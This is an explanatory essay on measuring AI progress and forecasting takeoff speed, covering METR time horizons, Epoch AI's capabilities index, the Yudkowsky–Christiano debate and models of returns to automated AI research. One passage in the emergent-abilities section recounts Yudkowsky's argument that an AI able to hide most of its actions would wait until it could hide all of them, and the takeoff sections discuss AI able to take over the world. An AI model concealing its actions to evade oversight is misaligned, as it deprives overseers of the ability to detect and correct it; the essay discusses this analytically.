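Most of these uncertainties affect the horizons more than the trend. If every human timing were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human timings. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

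An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If METR's timings for the longest tasks came from unusually strong specialists, a typical specialist might need 32 hours for the "16-hour" tasks. The horizon would then have doubled five times in the same period, or once every 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

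The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the first task set, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

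Automatic scoring also leaves out much of what makes work usable. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known programming benchmark's automated tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam's horizons are extrapolated from ECI scores, not measured by METR, so the extrapolation may explain some of the gap. Even a much smaller gap would make it unsafe to treat a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do a day and a half of ordinary research.

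### How Epoch AI combines many tests

Any one benchmark covers only a limited range of ability. Weak models all score close to zero on a hard test, and strong models all score close to 100% on an easy one. The ECI gets round this by linking 37 benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. It uses Ho and colleagues' statistical method, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

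*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))*

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

For example, suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have *s* equal to 1. Model A scores 50% on the old one and 5% on the new one. Model B scores 95% and 50%. By the formula, the new benchmark is 2.9 units harder than the old one, and B is 2.9 units more capable than A. If model C is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 95%, it is 2.9 units above B and therefore about 5.9 above A.

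The formula determines only the differences between models, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models and has no other meaning. METR's curve has much the same shape, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, while Epoch AI infers it from the scores of AI models. The ECI can therefore rank models, but it doesn't show how any of them compares with a person.

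In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports public index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra came out a little over a year after GPT-5 and scored 16 points more, close to the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for reasoning models. The index therefore shows fast growth but no obvious break in the trend since the one in early 2024. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the organization's standard for an employee.

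The ranking depends on which tests go into the index. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scores 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. Adding more programming tests could put Fable 5.1 first, and adding more mathematics tests could show faster progress at OpenAI.

Saturation affects the ECI as well. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. In the formula above, going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. On a test of 100 questions, one question near the top therefore counts as much as 17 in the middle, so a single faulty question could look like a sizeable improvement. A perfect score can't show how far a model's capability exceeds what the test requires. Epoch AI therefore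 needs a steady supply of harder tests to keep measuring at the same precision.

### How the scale changes the trend

Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it, and even perfect measurements would not show which scale is correct. Ord illustrates this with chess. Players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and 400 more points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Chess programs have improved by a fairly constant number of Elo points a year, which looks like linear progress. But each year's gain multiplies the odds of winning by a similar factor, so progress measured in odds is exponential.

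The ECI resembles Elo in that each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given question by a fixed factor. Linear growth in the index therefore means exponential growth in those odds.

Changing the scale can also turn steady progress into acceleration. Suppose an AI system makes fatal errors at a constant rate as it works through a task. If it succeeds on one-hour tasks with probability *p*, it succeeds on *t*-hour tasks with probability *p^t*, and its 50% time horizon is ln 0.5 / ln *p* hours. Now suppose its success rate on one-hour tasks rises by ten percentage points a year:

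| Year | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon | Growth in horizon over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 hours | – |
| 1 | 60% | 1.4 hours | 36% |
| 2 | 70% | 1.9 hours | 43% |
| 3 | 80% | 3.1 hours | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 6.6 hours | 112% |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite | – |

The success rate rises at a constant pace, while the horizon grows faster every year and becomes infinite in year 5. The infinite horizon means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on this kind of task. If the horizon had doubled every year instead, success on one-hour tasks would have risen from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, and a chart of success rates would have made it look as if progress was coming to an end.

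By the same reasoning, Ord says, a system with an infinite METR time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. But it might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might do the same tasks with far less compute or succeed at much harder ones.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (which becomes infinite at a finite date). This is a good reason to plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, where the trend is easy to follow, but it doesn't establish that capability itself grows exponentially.

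### Which claims of acceleration survive

A gradual speed-up is the easiest kind to create or remove by changing the scale. If a trend keeps rising, each level of ability can be scored by the date when a frontier model first reached it. On that scale, the frontier always advances by one year per year. A claim such as "six months of progress in two" also depends on the scale, because it compares an improvement at one level of ability with earlier improvements at lower levels, and these are equal in size only on the chosen scale.

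A sharp break in a trend is much more robust to the choice of scale than a gradual bend. A smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If progress on the ECI suddenly doubled in pace, it would also double on any smooth rescaling of the ECI. The best public candidate for such a break is the speed-up of early 2024, because it is about twofold in both the ECI and time horizons. The two measures use different tests, which makes a fluke less likely, although both include many of the programming tasks that companies train for. But with so few frontier models on either side of the break, the data cannot rule out a gradual bend. The same caution applies to the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found on Anthropic's internal version of the index, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated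 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

Claims about when models reach a fixed level of ability don't depend on the scale used to measure ability. If a forecaster expected a model to pass a particular test in 2028 and one passes it in 2026, progress was faster than forecast, whether the scores are in percentages, odds or hours. If one company takes 12 months to get from GPT-5's level to GPT-6 Astra's and another takes six, the second made that progress faster on every scale. The length of a takeoff between two concrete milestones doesn't depend on the scale either.

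Ord shows that some changes of scale also preserve growth to infinity by a finite date. If a measure becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. But taking logarithms can make growth that is merely faster than exponential look slower than exponential. And on a scale with a maximum, such as a success rate, even an infinite value becomes 100%.

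## Will the last stretch to human level be gradual or sudden?

Capabilities have risen fairly steadily so far, though the pace increased in 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a sudden change at some point before AI can do everything people can. Paul Christiano expects that before each very capable system there will be a slightly less capable one that has already changed the world a good deal. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the transcript of their long online debate about this.

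### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people have landed on the Moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning the way the brain processes information. Natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, our ancestors would have reached human intelligence much sooner. He also sees no sign in the fossil record that each improvement took far longer than the one before, as it should have if returns were diminishing sharply.

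The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a brain that did the same thinking with less tissue would save a lot of food. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient. They grew fourfold instead, and Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. If AI works the same way, a better method would also make the chips a company already owns more valuable.

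Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. A chimpanzee with slightly more scientific talent would not have had more offspring than others, so a simple change that made chimpanzees far better at science could have gone unused for millions of years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions overnight. AI developers are always looking for ways to make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects them to find the important changes early, while the resulting systems are still weak, and to improve them gradually.

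Yudkowsky thinks the example still counts despite this. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a brain suited to chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and that same brain could also design nuclear power stations. Evolution had added relatively few genes, so he concludes that a small change in design can produce a very broad gain in ability. AI developers might come across such a change too.

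Both points can be true, because knowing that such a change exists does not tell us when developers will find it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo took up that question in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, where he gave rough odds for three explanations of why other animals have so little culture. He gave 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution did not directly select for cultural skills, 40% to culture being of little use to animals that lack other abilities, and 15% to cultural skills being too complex for them to acquire. The last two explanations favour a sudden takeoff, so the odds are slightly against Christiano.

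Culture might be of little use until animals copy each other very accurately. If they copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten animals before one gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts about 20 steps, and at 99% about 100. Later improvements in copying therefore help much more than early ones, so someone breeding chimpanzees for usefulness might have given up before the chimpanzees copied well enough for culture to be valuable.

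However, AI differs from animals in ways that make a sudden leap less likely. An animal has to do everything needed for its own survival, whereas people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities. Ngo points out that a system with uneven abilities can therefore be very valuable. Language models also absorb a great deal of human culture from what people have written. Much of humanity's advantage came from passing on knowledge, and AI can't gain that advantage a second time. Yudkowsky accepts that some gains happen only once but doubts that all the big ones are in the past. People still can't copy themselves, add brain tissue or rewrite the way they think.

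Even the human leap took time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* counts about seven million years from the split with chimpanzees, out of 500 million years of animal evolution. Scaled to the history of AI since 1955, that is about one year. The essay describes the comparison as very forced, and the example probably shows only that sudden gains in general ability are possible.

### The last missing piece

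Some inventions do nothing useful until every part is in place. Yudkowsky says the Wright brothers had prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. He also finds no cryptocurrency before Bitcoin that had almost all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, an AI system with 19 of the 20 insights needed for human-level ability may have less than 95% of that ability, and its effect on the world could be smaller still.

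Christiano agrees that individual projects often go from failure to success in one step, but he doubts that the best system in a crowded field will do so. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading Go players, broke the trend because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by individual programmers. When many well-funded teams are already competing, they have already found the easy improvements. Christiano also argues that if a project could raise some sum to build an AI able to take over the world, someone could have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on a system that could transform the world but not take it over.

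Yudkowsky answers that regulation would prevent companies from earning much of that profit. He thinks a company could have the technology for a true self-driving car, and end the world with it, years before regulators approved the car. This helps explain why he expects so little economic warning. But the argument is about approval and adoption, so it doesn't show that the technology itself will arrive suddenly.

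Christiano's condition of a crowded field now largely holds. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and expected that to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Annual investment in AI chips and data centres alone is now approaching $1 trillion. A small group is therefore less likely to leap ahead with the methods everyone is already using. But Christiano's own list of past technologies includes one large exception, nuclear weapons, which had no predecessor with nearly the same effect.

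### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky also takes his model of self-improvement from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The average number of further splits that each split causes is *k*. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For AI, Yudkowsky uses *k* to mean the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

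A small change in *k* can make a big difference. If *k* is 0.999, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1,000, including the first, and then the process stops. If *k* is 1.001, each round is 0.1% bigger than the last, and after 10,000 rounds it is about 22,000 times the size of the first. This is why Yudkowsky expected, as early as 2008, that an AI system improving itself without help would either get stuck or take off.

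But growth can still be slow above the threshold. When *k* is 1.001, the size of a round doubles every 693 rounds, which takes less than 12 minutes if each round lasts a second and almost 58 years if each lasts a month. Yudkowsky's scenario needs *k* to be well above 1 and the rounds to be short, and he does not derive either from the existence of a threshold.

Christiano adds that AI progress already sustains itself through human researchers. AI would join that process, and would overtake the human contribution when the two were about equally fast. He asks why AI should overtake people only once it can double its capability in ten seconds, when it could do so while doubling still took a year. On his picture, AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it, and the doubling time would shorten from 12 months to six, then three. If it kept halving, all the doublings from the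 12-month one onward would fit into two years. This takeoff would be gradual in that each stage prepares the next, but it could still be over very quickly.

He allows one exception. He thinks a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research until it was very capable.

### Unused chips and data

That exception is a case of overhang, a stock of resources that a new method or decision could put to use all at once. The resources might be chips, text that companies have already collected, or capable AI not yet used for research. Yudkowsky's uranium pile can reach the threshold if someone just adds more uranium. He suggests that a promising AI design could similarly take off when an excited laboratory runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He admits he has almost no way to estimate how likely this is.

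Ngo's essay argues that the size of such a jump depends on whether insight and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, steady growth in computing power smooths out progress even when ideas arrive irregularly. If they are complements, each idea is worth more when there is more computing power to run it on, so a late discovery produces a bigger jump than an early one. Ngo tentatively leans towards complements for modern AI.

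In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened with scale, which supports that view. Researchers found the Transformer in 2017, so the advantage built up as compute budgets grew. If they had found it only in 2023, the whole gain of roughly 350-fold would have been available almost at once, equal to more than three and a half years of growth in training compute at the usual rate of fivefold a year.

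This can happen even if no chips are idle. By one estimate, OpenAI's final training runs used only a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so a company could give a promising method ten times as much compute by pausing its other work. It could not repeat that step a few months later. Developers also try new methods on small models first, which gives the company some warning, though outsiders might get none.

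### A method still to come

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects language models to level off as assistants to skilled people. Byrnes thinks full human-level AI needs a different method, closer to the way the brain learns. Byrnes distinguishes knowing how to do many things from being able to work out something new. In a 2023 exchange with Christiano, Byrnes argued that current models can work out new things to a small extent, but go wrong if left to keep doing so indefinitely. A system that could keep inventing concepts, correcting its mistakes and permanently learning from both might improve without limit. Byrnes thought radically superhuman AI would probably arrive less than two years after knowledge of how such a system works became widespread.

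Christiano tried to test the fast view against AI revenue. Suppose the view implies that general AI's annual revenue before takeoff will reach somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely to be the last. Revenue of $1 billion would then rule out a third of the range, and $100 billion would rule out two-thirds, which should triple the odds of a slow takeoff relative to a fast one. Byrnes objected that the theory makes no prediction about income from language models because it concerns a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, just as the conservation of energy doesn't predict how fast tritium decays.

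The objection works against Christiano's particular range of figures, but evidence could still count against the theory. If language models transformed the economy on their own, they would have produced a slow takeoff before the new method arrived. The claim that language models will level off has also become harder to defend. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest problems is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models mostly recombine what people have written. However, a mathematics test doesn't measure permanent learning from experience, which is a separate ability.

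### Sudden scores and smooth skills

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) seemed to provide direct evidence of jumps. It collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the improvement. If that was typical, nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do.

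Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of the jumps. On one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, performance improved smoothly.

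A model's score on a task can stay near zero and then rise sharply even while its underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it produces a correct answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% accuracy per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35%, and at 99% it succeeds 90%.

This removed much of the mystery, but steady improvement in a skill can still abruptly change what the skill is good for. An accountant, for example, has no use for a total with even one wrong digit. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about deception. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Someone who measured the underlying skill would see the change coming, provided they knew which skill to measure.

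### The trends and Claude Mythos Preview

Broad measures of capability have mostly changed pace without jumping. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the 2024 speed-up in its capabilities index to April and finds a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizons that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links the speed-up to reasoning models and warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Reasoning training was the most important new method of those years, but after it arrived the index kept rising in a straight line, only more steeply, which is quite different from how a sudden takeoff from a new method would look.

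The best candidate for a jump since then is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its leading models' scores on its internal version of the index and compared their slopes. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend. The 4.3 figure comes from placing the bend at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, which leaves only two models on the later line. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the ratio would have been about half that.

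The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* took its title from the highest ratio. Anthropic figures quoted in a comment under the post suggest a smaller jump. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, which puts it about five months ahead of that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only one point above the trend, within the margin of error.

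Anthropic reported large error bars, partly because few of its tests were hard enough to measure the new model precisely. It also said that a different reasonable choice of tests could change the result. After interviewing the people involved, the company credited the gains it could identify to human research, but kept the details secret. If that is right, AI improving itself did not cause the jump.

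Computer security gave clearer results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The evidence about finding weaknesses was much less clear. In May 2026, 21 organizations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had given companies up to $100 million in credits to look for them. In the code library curl, which several AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

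Epoch AI also compared an early internal version of Mythos Preview with the version that partner companies received in April. The early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at security tasks, and the April version was much stronger. Some of what looks like a jump to outsiders may therefore be fast, continuous progress that they see only when the company releases a model.

A gain of five to seven months in one release is large by recent standards but tiny compared with the difference between chimpanzees and people. Progress at Anthropic may have stayed faster afterwards. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November that the pace had about doubled. That would be a change of pace, like the one in 2024.

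### What a smooth record can rule out

People who expect a sudden takeoff often reply that they were never arguing about progress before AI automated research. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said his more confident claims were about what happens after AI is well past its early, turbulent stage. In another exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky considered an AI civilization that developed without human help. Christiano asked why it should make almost no progress and then suddenly progress very fast. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for predictions about global warming in the time of *Homo erectus*.

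Christiano objected that AlphaGo and GPT-3 cannot count as successes for a theory compatible with almost anything before the end. When he and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet, they discussed Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano predicted that it would bring in a modest income that would grow steadily. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

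The smooth record is more relevant to some of Yudkowsky's arguments than to others. If general ability depended on a few decisive insights, some of the many abilities that models have gained since 2021 should have arrived in large jumps, but few did. The chain reaction he describes starts only when AI can do most of the work of improving AI, so a decade of smooth progress led by human researchers is weak evidence about it.

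## If AI does all the AI research, does progress accelerate or fade?

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each generation of AI researchers may face harder problems than the last. An intelligence explosion would therefore not necessarily follow once machines could design better machines, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

Whether progress accelerates or fades depends on how much more research each improvement takes than the last. Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its software, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the one before, the larger workforce finishes the next one in three-quarters of the time the last one took. If each takes three times as much research, the next one takes one and a half times as long. After a doubling that took 4.5 months, the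 next three would take 3.4, 2.5 and 1.9 months in the first case, and 6.8, 10.1 and 15.2 months in the second.

### A model of research

Economists describe this contest between extra researchers and harder problems with a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI, its main equation is:

*dA/dt = A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software, usually measured as its efficiency, *dA/dt* is how fast that quality is rising, and *E* is the amount of research labour. This version leaves out data and the compute used for experiments. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *g*, which is the pace of progress:

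*g = E*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ measures how much the pace of research increases when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling their number multiplies the pace by 2^λ, so it doubles the pace if λ is 1 and raises it by 41% if λ is 0.5. Economists usually expect λ to be 1 or less because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect.

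The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same number of researchers, doubling *A* divides the pace by 2^β. If β and λ are both 1, a company has to double its research staff each time its software doubles in quality to keep improving at the same percentage rate. In the example above, λ is 1 and β is either 0.58 or 1.58. Studies of software and of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, imply that β is above zero. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress.

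If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is no longer fixed. On a given stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so *E = kA*, where *k* depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the formula for the growth rate gives:

*g = k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress fades. If they are equal, progress continues at a constant rate. Economists call the ratio *r = λ/β* the returns to research effort. Fully automated research accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

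The threshold is 1 because automated labour grows as fast as software does. For *g* to stay constant, labour growth has to offset the growing difficulty exactly, which means software grows *r* times as fast as labour. If *r* is 2, labour has to grow only 10% a year to keep software growing 20% a year. Automated labour would grow 20%, twice as fast as necessary, so the pace would rise. If *r* is 0.5, automated labour would grow only half as fast as necessary, so the pace would fall.

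Cunningham and colleagues state a more general condition for acceleration using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop, then add the products. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even if outside inputs don't grow.

In the fully automated case, *A* affects *dA/dt* through two loops. First, existing software affects how hard the next improvement is, with an elasticity of 1−β. Second, software that is 1% more efficient supplies 1% more labour, which raises *dA/dt* by λ%, so this loop contributes λ. The total is 1−β+λ, which exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β, that is, when *r* exceeds 1. The general version also covers research that people still partly do, and for that case Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation from current data, discussed later, puts AI below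 the threshold.

Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1+λ−β, but from here on it means the ratio λ/β. Both pass 1 at the same point, but if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.25. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the exponent determines how sharply.

### Estimates of *r*

When progress is steady, software grows *r* times as fast as research effort, so researchers can estimate *r* by dividing software's past growth rate by that of research effort. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each change adds to its playing strength. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those gains into the computing time that would have produced the same improvement. It measures research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes, and estimates *r* at 0.83 with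 a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is therefore only a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1.

For four other fields, including computer vision and linear programming, the researchers had only an average rate of software progress and a count of people publishing relevant work. Their central estimates of *r* were all above 1, but the differences from 1 were not statistically significant. They trusted the chess result more because the data were better. For the whole American economy, they cite an estimate of 0.32 and got 0.25 in their own replication. Software research seems to bring higher returns than research in general, but not clearly high enough to pass the threshold.

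Most of the current debate about AI relies on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill took earlier estimates of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research labour. They started with a wide range of values for λ and β, then gave more weight to those that fitted the data.

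Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so progress in either could accelerate sharply or fade.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't depend on papers, since many people who train models at AI companies may not publish. They estimated that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, means that research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of input growth gives an *r* of about 0.96.

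So for language models, *r* is about 1.9 if we measure research effort by papers, and just under 1 if we measure it by OpenAI's staff and compute. The rate of software progress matters as much as the measure of effort. The 4.5-month doubling time comes from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's figures would give an *r* of 1.6. Ho's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year, from Epoch AI's later review, would put *r* anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4.

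### How fast would progress accelerate?

Chan and colleagues calculate a timetable from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. The central values, averaged across the three fields, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes *r* about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next four take about 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months. The pace reaches ten times today's after about eight and a half doublings, or roughly 17 months. Progress that takes a year today would then take about five weeks.

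If the formula held indefinitely, software quality would become infinite after 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. But a process that eventually levels off can still follow such a curve while capability rises by many orders of magnitude, just as a population can grow exponentially for a long time before it runs out of food.

A bigger problem is the λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Two equal teams working independently would do at most twice the work of one, and probably less because they would repeat some of it. Ho and Whitfill concede in a note that an exponent above 1 is unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that their ratio is still reasonably accurate.

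The steady-growth formula explains why that hope is plausible. With a single average growth rate for software and another for labour, the data mainly constrain the ratio. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits about as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 0.72. These pairs have the same *r*, but they give quite different timetables:

| λ | β | *r* = λ/β | Exponent 1+λ−β | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
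|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 17 months | About 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 23 months | About 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 44 months | About 15 million-fold |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Never | – |

If the estimate of *r* is right, lowering λ to 1 delays the tenfold pace by about six months. Lowering it to 0.5, which allows for a lot of duplicated work, delays it by more than two years. With a lower λ, software also has to improve far more before progress reaches that pace. Nobody knows whether a 370-fold software improvement is possible on today's chips, and a 15 million-fold improvement seems much less plausible.

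The last row keeps β at 1.01 and changes only λ. Progress then slows very slightly, by about 7% over ten doublings. This shows how close the estimates are to the threshold, but the row is less well supported than the others. It implies that software grew slightly more slowly than research labour, whereas in Ho and Whitfill's data on papers it grew faster. Anyone who prefers this row needs a reason to think *r* itself is lower than 1.39, not just that λ can't exceed 1.

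With Stockfish's *r* of 0.83, progress clearly slows. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take more than six years, compared with a little over three years at a constant pace and about 17 months in the original example.

The starting pace also matters. At the threefold annual growth that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, the first doubling would take 7.6 months, and the 17 months would become 29.

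### Why the true *r* could be higher or lower

Rising compute is probably the most serious problem with the estimates. Some software gains, such as those from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, depend on larger training runs. Chan and colleagues say that crediting all these gains to research labour would make *r* too high for predicting what happens when the stock of chips stops growing.

The conclusion would change if even a modest share of past efficiency growth came from rising compute. An *r* of 1.39 would fall below 1 if that share, measured in logarithms, were more than 28%, and would fall to 0.69 if it were half. Even the estimate of 1.9 for language models would fall below 1 if the share were a little under half, and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that it could be that large.

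The measures of labour are also poor. Counts of papers or authors in one field leave out useful work in others. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique strongly inspired by research on computer vision. But adding every computer vision paper would count too much, because most have little to do with language models.

An undercount of researchers matters only if the number left out grew at a different rate from the number included. If both groups doubled every year, leaving one out would not change *r*. Ho and Whitfill suspect that staff and compute grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, counting the universities' work would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise the estimate of *r* based on OpenAI. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better reasoning and tool use. Counting these would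 also raise *r*.

The model's treatment of intelligence is harder to correct. If *A* measures how efficiently an AI model runs, *E = kA* holds exactly, because halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of researchers the company can run. But the AI estimates mostly measure training efficiency. Better training methods give the company a more capable model for the same compute, not twice as many copies of the old one. To use those estimates, the modeller has to assume that doubling training efficiency helps research as much as doubling the number of researchers.

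A small change in that assumption changes the threshold a lot. If doubling training efficiency were worth only 41% more researchers, *E* would rise with the square root of *A*, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If it were worth four times as many researchers, progress would accelerate with any *r* above 0.5.

Chan and colleagues point out that many mediocre researchers may never replace one genius, so a more capable model could be worth far more than extra copies. Ho and Whitfill agree that intelligence might bring very high returns, and note that infinite copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little. But they add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. If progress were measured by growth in intelligence, past research would look less productive and *r* would be lower.

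Ord says a model based on efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion" or a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He therefore treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that brought faster progress. This is a fair reason to expect more acceleration than the model predicts, but only if its other assumptions hold.

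Even an accurate estimate of *r* would eventually go out of date, because *r* must fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. It could fall earlier if AI is better at improving some parts of the software than others. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. For example, if two necessary processes each use half of the compute, improving only one of them can at most double total efficiency.

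### A workforce of millions

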